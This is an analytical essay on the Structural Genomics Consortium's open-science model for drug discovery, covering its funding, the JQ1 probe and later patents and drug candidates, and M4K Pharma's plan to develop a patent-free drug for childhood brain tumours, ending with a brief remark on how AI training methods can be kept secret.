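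The evaluators had trouble establishing what the SGC itself had caused. De Vrueh and Crommelin report that the evaluators saw this as a key limitation, because many groups contribute to any scientific advance and the credit is hard to divide. Interviews with funders are also weak evidence, since people who have approved a payment seldom call it a mistake. Interviewing former funders helps, but interviewing companies that considered joining and refused would have revealed more about the fee. Ammon Salter of Warwick Business School similarly suggested at the 2026 panel that evaluators of such partnerships collect information on projects that funders had considered and turned down, and compare results with those of similar schemes at similar cost.

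RAND Europe concluded that the SGC was a viable model that appealed to investors. The consortium has survived, but GSK, Novartis and Eli Lilly were no longer members in its fifth phase.

### New subjects and new funders

Once the SGC has solved most of the structures a company wants, another five years of structures is worth less to that company. The consortium has dealt with this by changing its focus about once a decade, from structures to probes and now to data for AI.

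The change to probes brought in at least one lasting member, Pfizer, which joined the chemistry programme in 2010 and became a member of the SGC in the 2011 renewal. That renewal added work on antibodies and chemical tools, and in the fourth phase the consortium introduced target enabling packages. The SGC was founded to solve structures, but *The SGC beyond structural genomics* concedes that their promise to speed up the design of drug molecules "remains largely unfulfilled".

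New subjects also attracted funders interested in particular diseases. A Huntington's disease foundation joined, and the Gates Foundation paid for work on tuberculosis and malaria. According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *open science*, the US National Institute on Aging awarded a grant expected to total $37.5 million over five years for a centre that makes open tools for Alzheimer's research. Emory University leads the centre, and the SGC shares the money with it and several other institutions.

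The SGC needed the variety because it had more competition. De Vrueh and Crommelin cite a count in which new partnerships of this kind rose from 8 a year in 2001–2003 to 54 a year in 2011–2013. By then, a company with a fixed budget for shared research could choose among dozens.

The biggest AI project is LIGAND-AI, which Pfizer and the SGC lead. It began in January 2026 with a budget of more than €60 million over five years, as much as twelve full members would pay. According to Abcam (2026), a British supplier of proteins and antibodies, the project's 18 partners in nine countries plan to test thousands of proteins, produce billions of data points on which molecules bind to them, and train AI models to predict binders for other proteins. The project will publish all its data. Its funding comes from the Innovative Health Initiative, another partnership between the European Union and industry,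 with additional contributions from two of the partners.

Ten of the 18 partners are companies, and five of those (AstraZeneca, Chemspace, Novo Nordisk, Nuvisan and Pfizer) also had people on the SGC's board that June. European funding and a new subject probably helped attract some of them. Abcam's interest differs from a drug company's because its business is selling research materials. It will make proteins for the project, and it stands to gain if more scientists start to work on more proteins.

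The consortium's changes of subject have therefore done more to attract new funders than to keep existing ones. This is enough to keep it running, but every few years it has to persuade a largely new set of companies to fund it.

### Do taxpayers subsidise drug companies?

Public funders used to ask Edwards why the SGC needed their money if industry saw its value, while companies asked why they should pay for basic science. Salter raised a sharper version of the public funders' concern when he warned the 2026 panel about "innovation theatre", in which companies use the language of openness to get public money for research they would have had to do anyway.

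The public has paid a lot. By the end of the third phase, Genome Canada and the Ontario government had together given the SGC about $88 million, not much less than the nearly $100 million from the nine companies. (Edwards told Research Money that the SGC had attracted "hundreds of millions of dollars from industry", which is hard to reconcile with the university's figure unless he was also counting in-kind contributions.) Universities provide a less visible subsidy by covering the overheads that the SGC won't pay.

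The SGC's supporters answer that company money pays for public goods. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, a 2015 paper from inside the consortium, argues that pooling public and private funds reduces duplication and spreads risks and costs that no single institution could bear. Ordinary publicly funded research can end in a university patent licensed exclusively to one company. The no-patent rule prevents that, but it doesn't resolve Salter's objection, because a company may still have saved money on work it was going to do.

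The value of the public subsidy depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have solved a structure and kept it secret, public money bought disclosure and spared its rivals from repeating the work. This must have happened with some proteins, since Edwards admitted to Donner that companies' own structural biologists could have tackled any problem without the SGC. If nobody would have studied the protein, public money helped to buy new knowledge, and the SGC's preference for neglected proteins suggests that this is common. The subsidy is wasted only when a company would have published the same work promptly without help, and companies had little reason to do that.

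The criticism is stronger for the benefits that outsiders don't get. The large firm in the table pays €5 million and receives joint projects, placements and early access worth €2.5 million, so half of its fee supports work that everyone can use. If those private benefits were worth more than the fee, the public would be helping to pay for a company's head start. The longer confidential period the SGC introduced in June 2026 makes early access more valuable, but a full membership still costs €5 million, as in the previous phase.

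## What came of the released structures and probes

The best-documented case of scientists using the SGC's results is JQ1, a chemical probe that the SGC and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston published in 2010. It shows how quickly researchers take up a free tool, but it is an imperfect example of patent-free research because Dana-Farber had already applied for patents.

### What JQ1 does

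JQ1 blocks the BET proteins, whose bromodomains bind to acetyl tags on histones. One of these proteins, BRD4, helps switch on genes that make cells grow. In NUT midline carcinoma, a rare and incurable cancer, two chromosomes have exchanged pieces, so the cell makes a protein that combines parts of BRD4 and another protein, NUT. The fused protein binds to the packed DNA, keeps the cell dividing and stops it from maturing.

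The idea for JQ1 came from a drug company's patents. According to *Targeting bromodomain-containing proteins*, Mitsubishi Tanabe of Japan described a class of compounds for bowel disease in a 1996 patent. In a 2009 patent document on cancer, the company reported that such compounds stop bromodomains from binding to tagged histones. James Bradner and Jun Qi at Dana-Farber learned of the later result and designed a stronger molecule. *Achieving clinical success with BET inhibitors as anti-cancer agents* also traces JQ1 to weaker compounds in the company's patents. In this case, the duty to publish a patent helped another laboratory improve on the compound.

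*Selective inhibition of BET bromodomains* (Filippakopoulos, Qi and colleagues, 2010) describes the design and testing of JQ1. The molecule shares its core with the sedatives alprazolam and triazolam, so Qi and Bradner added a bulky side group, partly to prevent it from binding to the brain receptor on which those drugs act. They used a computer to fit candidates into the pocket of BRD4, whose structure was already public. SGC scientists in Oxford, led by Stefan Knapp, measured the binding. JQ1 bound to BRD4's two bromodomains at about 50 and 90 nanomolar, within the 100-nanomolar limit for a probe. In a panel of 37 bromodomains, it showed no significant binding to any outside the BET family. Its mirror image bound to none of the 37, which made it a good control.

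The team also tested whether JQ1 pulls BRD4 off the DNA in living cells. They gave BRD4 a fluorescent tag, bleached a small spot in the nucleus, and timed how long the glow took to return as unbleached protein moved in. The glow normally returns slowly because much of the BRD4 is stuck in place, but with JQ1 it returned at once. When treated with JQ1, cancer cells with the fused protein began to mature within a day and many later died, while cells without the fused protein kept growing. In mice with tumours grown from patients' cells, daily JQ1 slowed tumour growth and lengthened survival.

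### How researchers used it

According to *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, advice from GSK's scientists led the SGC to start the project on NUT midline carcinoma, and the partners designed, made and tested JQ1 within 11 months. The SGC then gave the molecule to other laboratories. GSK and Pfizer released their own BET probes, I-BET and PFI-1.

The SGC says that within half a year scientists had used the three compounds to link bromodomains to leukaemia, multiple myeloma, overgrowth of the heart muscle, HIV infection and septic shock. Outsiders did not do all of this work, since the SGC cites the same paper for septic shock and for GSK's I-BET. *Establishing a reliable framework for harnessing the creative power* adds fibrosis, a chronic lung disease and male contraception to the list, and credits the free release of JQ1 with helping many new biotechnology companies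 start.

*Recommended Tool Compounds* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2025) still recommends JQ1 for research, but it was never likely to become a medicine because it dissolves poorly and the body clears it fast. Half of a dose is gone in about an hour, according to the review *BET Bromodomain Inhibitors*. Anyone who wanted a drug against BET proteins had to make a different molecule, which they could patent.

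### Who filed patents

Dana-Farber filed its first US patent application on 14 May 2010, more than four months before the JQ1 paper appeared, and two more in August. In October the newsletter SciBX summarised the research in *Bromodomain containing 4 (BRD4); nuclear protein in testis (C15orf55; NUT)* (2010), which reported that a patent application covered "JQ1 derivatives" and that Dana-Farber was offering licences.

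Dana-Farber owns the resulting patent, *Compositions and methods for treating neoplasia, inflammatory disease and other disorders* (Bradner and Qi, 2015). A grant from the US National Institutes of Health helped pay for the work, so the US government has certain rights in it. The patent would normally run until May 2031. Dana-Farber obtained two more patents under the same title (Bradner and Qi, 2016; Bradner and Qi, 2019). It shares an Australian patent, *Compositions and methods for treating leukemia* (Bradner, Zuber and colleagues, 2011), with Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. That patent relies on the same first filing.

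It is less clear whether any of these patents covers JQ1 itself. The claims in the 2015 patent, which define what the owner can stop others from doing, show molecules as drawings, without naming them. The word "derivatives" in SciBX suggests that Dana-Farber mainly wanted to patent compounds derived from JQ1. The patent's description covers a very wide range of these through a general formula but excludes a few combinations, probably because Mitsubishi Tanabe had already published them.

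Dana-Farber's filings seem to conflict with the rule that neither the SGC nor its collaborators will patent joint work. The 2015 patent lists only Bradner and Qi as inventors, so the SGC's own scientists seem to have kept their promise. Dana-Farber could argue that its chemists designed the molecule themselves and that the joint work began with the testing, but the SGC describes the design as part of the collaboration. The SGC's current policy requires its scientists to stop a collaborator from restricting research use, and Dana-Farber's patents did not prevent laboratories from getting JQ1 and experimenting with it. The patents do affect a company that wants to sell one of the related compounds they cover.

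*Open Science Meets Stem Cells* counts more than 100 patents that followed the release of JQ1, none of them on JQ1 itself. The patent review *BET bromodomain inhibitors* found filings from universities, biotechnology firms and drug companies, and says the early ones mostly covered variations on inhibitors that others had already reported. The SGC's rule allows such patents.

### The drug candidates

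*Chemogenomics for drug discovery* (Quinlan and Brennan, 2021) compares chemical probes, most of them from the SGC, with drug candidates that resemble them. The table lists seven of its examples and the status of each candidate in March 2021.

| Probe | Candidate and company | Connection | Position in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQ1 | I-BET762, GSK | Similar structure, found in a separate screen | In trials for leukaemia, breast and prostate cancer |
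| JQ1 | OTX015, OncoEthix, later Merck | Nearly the same structure, found in a separate screen | Merck had ended the programme |
| JQ1 | CPI-0610, Constellation | Chemists used JQ1 as a model | Phase 2 trial for myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer |
| PFI-1 | Mivebresib, AbbVie | Similar method and way of binding | Little effect alone; in a trial with another drug |
| CBP-30 | CCS1477, CellCentric | Same chemical core | Phase 1 trials for prostate and blood cancers |
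| EPZ004777 | Pinometostat, Epizyme | The company improved its own probe | No effect alone; results of a combination trial awaited |
| UNC0638 and A-366 | EZM8266, Epizyme | Probes may have inspired the project | Stopped before trials because of toxicity |

CPI-0610 shows the clearest influence of an SGC probe. Constellation's chemists started from a small fragment that bound to BRD4 at 20,000 nanomolar. Adding a ring like the one in JQ1 lowered that figure to 440, and further changes lowered it to 39. In patients the molecule had a half-life of 23 hours, long enough for one pill a day.

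In mice with myelofibrosis, JQ1 had worked markedly well in combination with ruxolitinib, an existing treatment, so Constellation tried CPI-0610 with ruxolitinib in patients. By 2021, every patient whose response doctors could assess had improved by the trial's measures. Because all of them were also taking ruxolitinib, the result does not show how much CPI-0610 added.

The drug candidate CCS1477, for example, improves on the probe CBP-30. CBP-30 bound to its target about 40 times more strongly than to BRD4, but liver enzymes destroyed it within an hour. CCS1477 has the same core, binds to its target about 170 times more strongly than to BRD4, and patients can take it by mouth. Quinlan and Brennan note the resemblance but have no account from CellCentric of how it designed the drug.

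The other connections are weaker. GSK found I-BET762 by screening for compounds that make cells produce more of a protein called apolipoprotein A1, and only later discovered that these compounds work by binding to BET proteins. It announced the molecule within months of JQ1. OTX015 came from a screen for compounds that affect how cells stick together. For DOT1L, Epizyme influenced the SGC, which drew on the company's EPZ004777 to make its probe SGC0946.

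The review *Bridging BET bromodomain and immune checkpoint inhibitors through generative bioorganic frameworks* wrongly lists I-BET762 and OTX015 among the molecules derived from JQ1, apparently because they resemble it. In 2015, the SGC similarly presented twelve registered trials of BET inhibitors as a result of open probes. Five of the twelve tested I-BET762 or OTX015, which came from separate screens. Another five tested CPI-0610 or TEN-010, a close relative of JQ1 from the company Tensha. The remaining two tested mivebresib and a Bayer compound. AbbVie's chemists compared their starting fragment with JQ1's crystal structure when they designed mivebresib, so JQ1 probably helped with about half of the twelve trials.

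None of the seven candidates in the table had reached the market by March 2021, and several had failed. OTX015 caused serious side effects and shrank few tumours, while pinometostat alone had no effect on the cancer. Most drug candidates fail, so these results are only weak evidence against the probes. But Quinlan and Brennan chose probes that had a matching candidate, so their review doesn't show how many probes led to no drug candidate.

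### What Arshad and colleagues measured

Arshad, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Open Access Could Transform Drug Discovery*, tried to measure the effect of openness by comparing JQ1 with similar molecules that companies had developed in the conventional way, without sharing them. They tracked the research on each molecule in Web of Science, a database of papers and citations, and the patents in the Thomson Innovation database.

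JQ1 did better on both measures. More researchers took it up, from a wider range of fields, and more patents followed from it. The paper concludes that open research does not leak commercial intellectual property, despite companies' fears, and may make drug discovery cheaper and more efficient.

The first finding is believable and not very surprising, since a laboratory will try a free molecule sooner than one it has to negotiate for. JQ1's other advantages may also explain part of the difference. It was the first BET inhibitor described in a journal, the paper appeared in *Nature*, and the molecule was potent and selective. A secret molecule with the same qualities might also have attracted many researchers once its owner published it. Three of the ten authors worked at the SGC, but a sceptic could repeat their searches.

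The patent count is harder to interpret. The study treats more patents as a sign of more innovation, and some of them surely protect useful molecules. But companies also patent minor variations to keep competitors out of an area, and the early filings on BET inhibitors were mostly variations. A hundred patents around a few proteins could recreate the anti-commons that Heller and Eisenberg described, at a stage closer to the finished medicine.

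The bigger problem is that JQ1 was not free of patents in the sense the comparison requires. Dana-Farber had applied for patents on related compounds before the paper came out and was offering licences within weeks. JQ1 stood out because anyone could get the molecule and use it. The study is therefore evidence for giving research tools away, which patent owners can also do, as the donors of probes have shown. It is much weaker evidence that the SGC needs to forbid patents.

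### What would have happened with patents

BET inhibitors would almost certainly have reached patients without JQ1. GSK already had its own, registered the first trial in April 2012, and had a commercial reason to continue. GSK was a member of the SGC and had advised it on bromodomains, so its work was arguably not wholly separate from the consortium's, but it found its molecule in its own screen.

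Work on inhibitors of the enzyme EZH2 gives another hint of what companies do when they compete in the usual way. Epizyme and GSK published similar inhibitors within ten days of each other. Epizyme had found its first lead by testing 180,000 compounds, while GSK had started from a molecule of its own. Both inhibitors were good research tools, and Epizyme's later EZH2 drug, tazemetostat, won American approval in 2020. The two companies duplicated much of each other's work, which is the waste that the SGC exists to prevent, though if either had stopped, the other would still have had competitors.

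Free distribution probably had more effect on who took part and how soon. The mouse experiment that led Constellation to combine its drug with ruxolitinib used JQ1, and academic groups could run such experiments without asking a company for permission. The SGC also points out that small firms sponsored nine of the first ten BET trials. But four of those nine tested OTX015, so not all nine can be credited to open probes.

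Nobody can tell from JQ1 alone how much difference unrestricted release makes, because it is a single case, chosen for study after it had succeeded. A fair test would start with pairs of similar proteins before anyone knew which would matter. One protein in each pair would get a probe with no conditions and the other a probe under an ordinary licence, and researchers would follow both for ten years. The finding that legal conditions on access reduced the use of compounds for nuclear hormone receptors supports the SGC's approach, but it doesn't show whether patents helped or harmed patients.

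### Why researchers crowd onto a few proteins

In epigenetics, the SGC could test Edwards's argument that a good tool draws scientists to a neglected protein. In 2010 more than 400 proteins were known to take part in epigenetic regulation, but by the SGC's count only one family, of just over 20 proteins, had publicly available inhibitors that worked in cells.

Research on BET proteins grew after JQ1 appeared, as Edwards would predict, but they weren't entirely neglected before. Scientists had known since the early 2000s that BRD4 was part of the fused protein in NUT midline carcinoma, which is why Bradner's group wanted an inhibitor. JQ1 made it easier to act on that existing interest. A stronger test would count the papers on each protein before it had a probe, then compare the later growth in papers with that for equally obscure proteins that never got one.

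In 2015 the SGC complained that researchers were giving the earliest probes far more attention than the newer ones, although all of them were available on the same terms. It blamed the aversion to risk in biomedical research. A more sympathetic explanation is that older probes come with more published data, which makes new results easier to interpret and to get past reviewers. Whatever the reason, if scientists move from one set of popular proteins to another, making a probe for a protein does not guarantee that anyone will use it, which is a problem for Target 2035.

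Companies also tend to pursue the same targets. The twelve trials of 2015 tested six different molecules against the same four proteins. Sharing JQ1 may have spared these companies some early research, but each still paid for its own chemistry, safety tests and trials. The duplication wasn't all waste, because the molecules behaved differently in patients. For example, CPI-0610 stayed in the body about four times as long as OTX015.

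### The structures, and who needed them

JQ1 also shows how a structure can be useful. Its designers had the structure of BRD4's first bromodomain with nothing bound to it, so they could assess how molecules might fit before making them. Few of the SGC's structures have led to a result that can be traced this clearly, and the case for the value of the rest depends more on how many there are.

Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009), in *SGC*, report that the consortium contributed 20.5 per cent of the novel structures that the Protein Data Bank released in 2008. They don't define "novel". The SGC was then solving about 170 structures a year, which would put the worldwide total at only about 850 novel structures. That seems low for proteins from all organisms, so the figure may cover only human proteins. Either way, it was a large share for one organisation. By October 2009 the SGC had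 released more than 800 structures, over 700 of which it called novel and unique. The releases included 61 per cent of all public structures from the group of parasites that causes malaria and toxoplasmosis.

A common criticism of structural genomics was that it solved the structures of proteins few scientists needed. This applies best to the Protein Structure Initiative, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and to similar programmes in Europe and Japan. According to Lee and colleagues, most of these early programmes aimed to explore the full variety of protein shapes and to improve the technology. They worked mainly on proteins from bacteria and other simple organisms, which are easier to make in the laboratory. Many of the proteins had no known function, and the programmes relied on other scientists to work out what they did.

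The SGC chose human proteins from medically relevant families, and usually knew what they did. Its funders supplied the list, so at least one of them had asked for each protein. These choices answer much of the criticism. The account comes from SGC staff, who had an interest in the contrast, but the difference in the choice of proteins is documented. The criticism still has some force, because the SGC's numerical targets favoured proteins that were easy to solve, and a nomination shows only that one funder was interested.

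Few figures show how much the structures were used. The SGC could not write a paper about every structure, so from 2005 it published interactive files that combined a structure with an explanation for scientists who weren't specialists. By 2009 it had made more than 500, and people had downloaded them about 25,000 times. That is around 50 downloads per file in four years, which is modest for work that could cost tens of thousands of dollars or more per protein. But specialists could get the coordinates directly from the Protein Data Bank, so the real number of users was higher.

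### After computers could predict structures

In 2021 DeepMind released free predicted structures for almost every human protein, so scientists who want a protein's general shape no longer have to wait for a laboratory to solve it. Additional routine structures lost most of their value. This would have been a serious problem for an organisation that still measured itself by the number of proteins it solved, but the SGC had by then moved most of its effort to probes.

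The SGC's older structures also helped train AlphaFold, because they were in the public archive that DeepMind used. They make up at most a few per cent of that archive, so AlphaFold would probably have worked without them. More importantly, structures that companies kept private contributed nothing to its training.

Chemists still need experiments to see how a protein looks with a molecule attached. While developing CBP-30, SGC chemists had a compound that bound to its target, CBP, 17 times more strongly than to BRD4, which was not selective enough. Crystal structures showed that one end of the compound took a different position in each protein. The chemists altered the molecule to favour the position that end took in CBP, and the ratio rose to about 40.

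A protein can also change shape around a molecule. Epizyme's first strong DOT1L inhibitor had a bulky group at one end, which pushed aside part of the protein and opened a pocket next to the one where SAM binds. Nobody had known the pocket existed, and a prediction of the empty protein would probably have shown it closed.

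## Taking a medicine to patients without patents

Companies that built on JQ1 took patented compounds related to it into trials, as the SGC expects. Mário Henrique Bengtson, a researcher at its Brazilian centre, told Toledo in about 2015, in *New initiative to accelerate preclinical drug assays*, that the work stays open until scientists have found active molecules and confirmed that the target matters, and that anyone can then invest in a product.

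A chemical probe costs about €2 million, but clinical trials can cost tens or hundreds of millions. It can take more than ten years to turn a promising molecule into a drug on sale, and by Toledo's account only about 4 per cent of candidates succeeded in trials. A company has to pay for the failures as well as the successes, and it normally recovers the cost through a patent on the final molecule. People around the SGC have tried more than once to develop medicines without such a patent.

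### Arch2POCM and the first proof in patients

In 2011 the SGC and Sage Bionetworks, an American non-profit that promotes data sharing in medicine, proposed a partnership called the Archipelago to Proof of Clinical Mechanism, or Arch2POCM. According to BioCentury's *Making the case for precompetitive clinical development*, it would make molecules against new targets and test them in people up to Phase II, with no patents and no restrictions on data. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, after Phase I trials that mainly check safety.

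The plan stopped at Phase II because that is where companies learn whether they chose the right target. In *Forgoing Patents, Open Science Firm Aims to Accelerate Drug Discovery* (Walter, 2019), Edwards put the failure rate at this stage at about 90 per cent and complained that companies repeat each other's failed programmes because they don't share the results. Duplicated trials cost far more than duplicated protein structures and expose more patients to a drug that cannot help them. Under Arch2POCM, one public trial could show every company that a target was bad. If the trial succeeded, each company could design and patent its own molecule for a target that was now much less risky.

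One failed trial doesn't always rule out a target, since the molecule may be at fault. The free-rider problem would also be worse than for protein structures. A company could save the cost of a whole trial by waiting for others to pay for it, while a company that expected success would have good reason to run the trial privately and keep its lead.

The organisers held a conference in April 2011, but no Arch2POCM trial seems to have followed. By about 2015 SGC scientists were proposing a more modest step, testing targets openly in cells and tissue from patients. Clinical research without patents was not new. According to *The fall of the innovation empire and its possible rise*, the Mario Negri Institute in Italy has done it since 1961. But an institute can run trials without having to find a manufacturer for a new molecule.

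### Who owns M4K Pharma and who pays for it

M4K Pharma (short for Meds for Kids) was set up to bring one unpatented drug to approval, and started work in November 2017. The drug is meant to treat diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma (DIPG), a tumour of the brain stem that mostly strikes children aged 5 to 10. Half of the children diagnosed die within a year. The Ontario Institute for Cancer Research (OICR) explains that surgery on the brain stem is dangerous, that chemotherapy has not improved survival beyond what radiation achieves, and that any drug has to cross the blood-brain barrier.

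About a quarter of these tumours have a mutation that makes the kinase ALK2 overactive, so M4K is looking for a molecule that blocks ALK2. In 2015 *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, a paper by people connected with the SGC, suggested combining open research with the work of patient foundations. One of its examples was fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a disease in which overactive ALK2 also plays a causal role and muscle turns to bone.

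*Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* (Morgan, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) describes the business plan. Edwards is a co-author, so the paper is the founders' own case for the company. A Canadian charity, the Agora Open Science Trust, owns all the shares. No executive, scientist, university or funder can receive shares or royalties, and Agora must spend any proceeds on open science and the public good. The founders thought people would hesitate to give time or money if they suspected someone else would get rich from it.

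The first large grant, C$2 million from OICR, covered M4K's running costs and part of the research. The Brain Tumour Charity funded related work at Oxford. Much of the rest came as free labour. Charles River Laboratories, which does research under contract for drug companies, lets employees donate time to charity, and its British chemists gave theirs to M4K. Reaction Biology tested compounds for free. Such firms usually work in confidence, so they also gained a project they could show to other clients.

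Senior scientists from Bayer, AbbVie and Boehringer Ingelheim advised M4K and passed on lessons from projects their companies had abandoned. The companies could also gain if M4K's drug works. They would learn that ALK2 is a good target, which is the kind of knowledge Arch2POCM was meant to produce, and one of them might license the drug.

All contributors agree not to patent their work for M4K. The team streams its monthly meetings, chemistry plans included, and leaves the recordings on YouTube. This attracts collaborators and creates prior art that makes it harder for outsiders to patent the same ideas.

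### How regulatory exclusivity replaces the patent

A company that wants to sell a new drug must give regulators its data from laboratory tests and trials. A maker of copies normally files a much shorter application, which relies on the original company's data. Regulatory exclusivity is a period in which regulators approve no copies by this route. It applies even if the drug has no patent and, in most large markets, even if the company has published the data.

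Drugs for rare diseases can get a second kind of exclusivity, called orphan drug exclusivity. While it lasts, no competitor may sell the same active ingredient for the same disease, even if it repeats every trial. Companies that hold patents want it as well. Aminex Therapeutics (2026) announced that its own DIPG treatment had received orphan status in the United States, which brings tax credits, fee waivers and seven years of exclusivity after approval.

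In 2018, Morgan and colleagues calculated how long regulatory exclusivity could protect a new DIPG drug. The periods include extensions for studies in children, and the two kinds of exclusivity run at the same time.

| Market | As a new active ingredient | As a drug for a rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.5 years | 7.5 years |
| European Union | 10 years | 12 years |
| Canada | 8.5 years | No separate period |
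| Japan | 8 years | 10 years |

Development uses up much of a patent's twenty years. By the founders' figures, the main patent on an American drug has an average of 11 or 12 years left at approval. Regulatory exclusivity lasts about as long in Europe, but about four years less in the United States. But it costs almost nothing to obtain, regulators enforce it automatically, and it starts only at approval, so slow research doesn't shorten it.

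M4K plans to publish its data under a click-wrap licence. Anyone could read the data and use them for research, but only M4K could authorise their use in an application to a regulator, so M4K would keep control of the right to sell the drug.

This protection has gaps:

- Some countries protect only undisclosed data, so a competitor there could use M4K's published results to register a copy. In a poor country that might help patients, but it also gives companies a reason to keep trial data secret.
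- Exclusivity goes to whoever wins approval. A rival could make the published molecule, run its own studies and get there first, although few companies are likely to try it for so rare a disease.
- Exclusivity covers one active ingredient, while a patent can cover a whole family of related molecules. A rival could alter M4K's compound, patent the new version and sell it in competition.

### How the price is meant to stay low

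Exclusivity is still a monopoly, so a drug without a patent may still be expensive. M4K relies on its ownership and on a contract to keep the price down. Once it has enough evidence that the drug is promising, it intends to license its data, marketing rights and exclusivity to a manufacturer that accepts limits on the price. By then, public and charitable money will have paid for the riskiest work, so the manufacturer should have fewer costs to recover.

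Morgan and colleagues point out that two non-profit developers, the Medicines for Malaria Venture and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, have won such terms from companies several times. They cite the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation as a cautionary example. It put $75 million into the drug ivacaftor and in 2014 sold its right to future royalties for $3.3 billion. The foundation had set no limit on the drug's price, and Vertex launched it at more than $300,000 per patient per year.

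The contract is the weakest part of the plan, because M4K hasn't negotiated it yet. The founders don't say what price would count as affordable, and a lower price will interest fewer manufacturers.

### Eight years to a candidate

M4K's chemists and their partners designed and tested hundreds of compounds. Some later ones blocked ALK2 at concentrations below 10 nanomolar and reached the brain in mice. On 8 December 2025 Agora chose an earlier molecule, M4K2009, as its lead candidate, according to Conscience's *Agora Open Science Trust selects lead development candidate for pediatric brain cancer* (2025). M4K2009 then entered the safety and manufacturing studies that regulators require before a first trial in people. In March 2026 a release from Enamine (2026), one of Agora's partners, still included an appeal for money to take the molecule into trials. No trial seems to have begun since,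 and no regulator has approved a medicine from any of these projects.

Conventional companies have moved faster in the same group of diseases. In August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Jazz Pharmaceuticals' Modeyso for diffuse midline glioma, a wider category that includes DIPG, after ten or eleven years of development, according to CityScene Columbus' *FDA approves new drug for rare brain tumor*. BrainChild Bio, which re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack the tumour, raised $116 million in September 2026, according to Wu (2026) in *BrainChild hauls in $116M to make cell therapies for childhood brain cancers*. It plans to enrol 75 patients in a Phase 2 trial and report results in 2028.

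The comparison is a little unfair to M4K, which has had a tiny fraction of that money. BrainChild's funding isn't typical venture capital either. A private family fund and foundation led the financing, and the children's hospital that launched the company also took part, according to BioSpace's *BrainChild Bio targets deadly brain cancer in children with $116M series A*. Still, BrainChild has the money for its trial and M4K doesn't.

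In 2019 Edwards was promoting Agora's other company, M4ND Pharma, which would apply the same model to Parkinson's disease and other disorders of the nervous system. Agora's recent descriptions of its projects don't mention the company.

### Turning a probe into a drug: PRMT6

Agora is also trying to develop a medicine for spinal bulbar muscular atrophy, or Kennedy's disease, directly from one of the SGC's probes. In this rare inherited condition, a faulty androgen receptor gradually destroys muscles and the nerves that control them. No drug slows the disease. PRMT6, an enzyme that attaches methyl groups to proteins, works with this receptor, so blocking the enzyme might help.

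The SGC had already made SGC6870, a selective PRMT6 probe that halves the enzyme's activity at 77 nanomolar. The project aims to develop the probe into a compound ready for preclinical work, according to Variational AI (2025), whose software proposes new molecules. Enamine makes the molecules, and the team will then test the best ones in nerve and muscle cells grown from patients.

In *New Open Science Project Funded to Accelerate Therapeutic Discovery* (2026), the Structural Genomics Consortium announces a project with a one-year grant from the Kennedy's Disease Association and promises that nobody will file a patent at any stage. The association, a patient charity, awarded a little over $900,000 that year across all its grants and fellowships. Such sums can pay for chemistry and cell tests but not for a trial. The project and Agora's third programme, on a rare liver disease, are both years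 behind M4K.

### Does exclusivity pay enough?

Investors can object that exclusivity is too short and too narrow to repay the cost of trials. DIPG, the disease M4K is working on, allows a rough check. About 300 American children develop it each year, and about 75 of them would have the ALK2 mutation, or some 560 over seven and a half years of exclusivity. Suppose that trials and approval cost $100 million, a figure invented for this example. Recovering that in the United States alone would take almost $180,000 per child, even if every eligible child received the drug. With eleven and a half years under a patent, it would still take about $116,000 per child.

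A patent would help with a disease this rare, but there are too few patients for it to solve the problem. Grants matter more, and so might a priority review voucher. The United States gives these vouchers to companies that win approval for drugs to treat certain childhood and tropical diseases. A company can use its voucher to speed up the review of another drug, or sell it. Vouchers sold for $110 million to $130 million in 2017 and 2018, enough to cover the whole hypothetical cost. M4K plans to use one, though the scheme for childhood diseases depends on Congress renewing it.

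The founders also argue that M4K can manage without venture capital. They say that venture funds supply only about $10 billion of the roughly $300 billion the world spends on biomedical research each year, and that openness gives M4K access to more of the rest. But much of the $300 billion is what drug companies spend on their own projects, which weakens their argument.

Their better evidence is a list of at least 26 drugs with new active ingredients that reached the American market between 1986 and 2014 with exclusivity but no listed patent. It includes the antidepressant Celexa and the schizophrenia drug clozapine. These drugs show that exclusivity can be worth having. But Celexa and clozapine were already on sale in Europe, so American exclusivity only had to justify the cost of bringing them to one more country, not the cost of inventing them.

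Morgan and colleagues think the model could also work for common diseases. That is harder to believe, because common diseases need larger trials and each lost year of monopoly costs far more. They have asked governments to grant extra exclusivity to companies that publish their data, file no patents and accept a price ceiling.

### Conscience and its exceptions

Conscience, a Canadian non-profit that funds open drug research, accepts part of the investors' objection. The SGC helped write the proposal that created Conscience. According to the University of Toronto's *Addressing gaps in drug development with an open drug discovery network*, the Canadian government gave it $49 million, and industry, grants and donors added $57 million. The Kennedy's Disease Association's *2025 research updates* (2025) puts Conscience's first funding round at $5 million. Agora Open Science Trust (2025) and its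 partners won about C$2.45 million of that for the brain tumour, Kennedy's disease and liver projects.

Conscience's open science policy requires funding recipients to share their results without patents by the end of the funding. They may keep regulatory exclusivity without justifying it, provided they share all their data. But according to the policy, exclusivity alone may be "insufficient to drive the investment required for full development". The policy also allows limited patents where patients would otherwise get no medicine.

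A company might, for example, own a cancer drug that could also treat a rare disease. It could keep its patent for cancer if it gave everyone a free licence to develop the drug for the rare disease. Conscience may also allow a patent on one use of a molecule if nobody would develop it for that use otherwise, as long as the data and all other uses stay open. A third exception covers defensive patents, which the owner may enforce only against people who try to block the drug's development.

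Applicants have to argue for an exception before they get funding, and Conscience publishes the reasons by the end of the project. These rules give more guidance than the SGC's policy does, but Conscience will find it hard to check applicants' claims, because any company can say that its investors insist on a patent.

The M4K project needed no exception. If exclusivity fails to attract a partner, this flexibility will come too late for M4K2009, because Agora has already published the molecule and can no longer patent it.

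## How alignment techniques are owned and shared today

M4K needs regulatory exclusivity because a rival can analyse a pill and copy it. AI companies are less exposed to copying because their customers send questions over the internet and get answers back without seeing how the models are trained. A developer can keep a training method secret and still sell what the method produces, so it has less reason than a drug company to seek patents.

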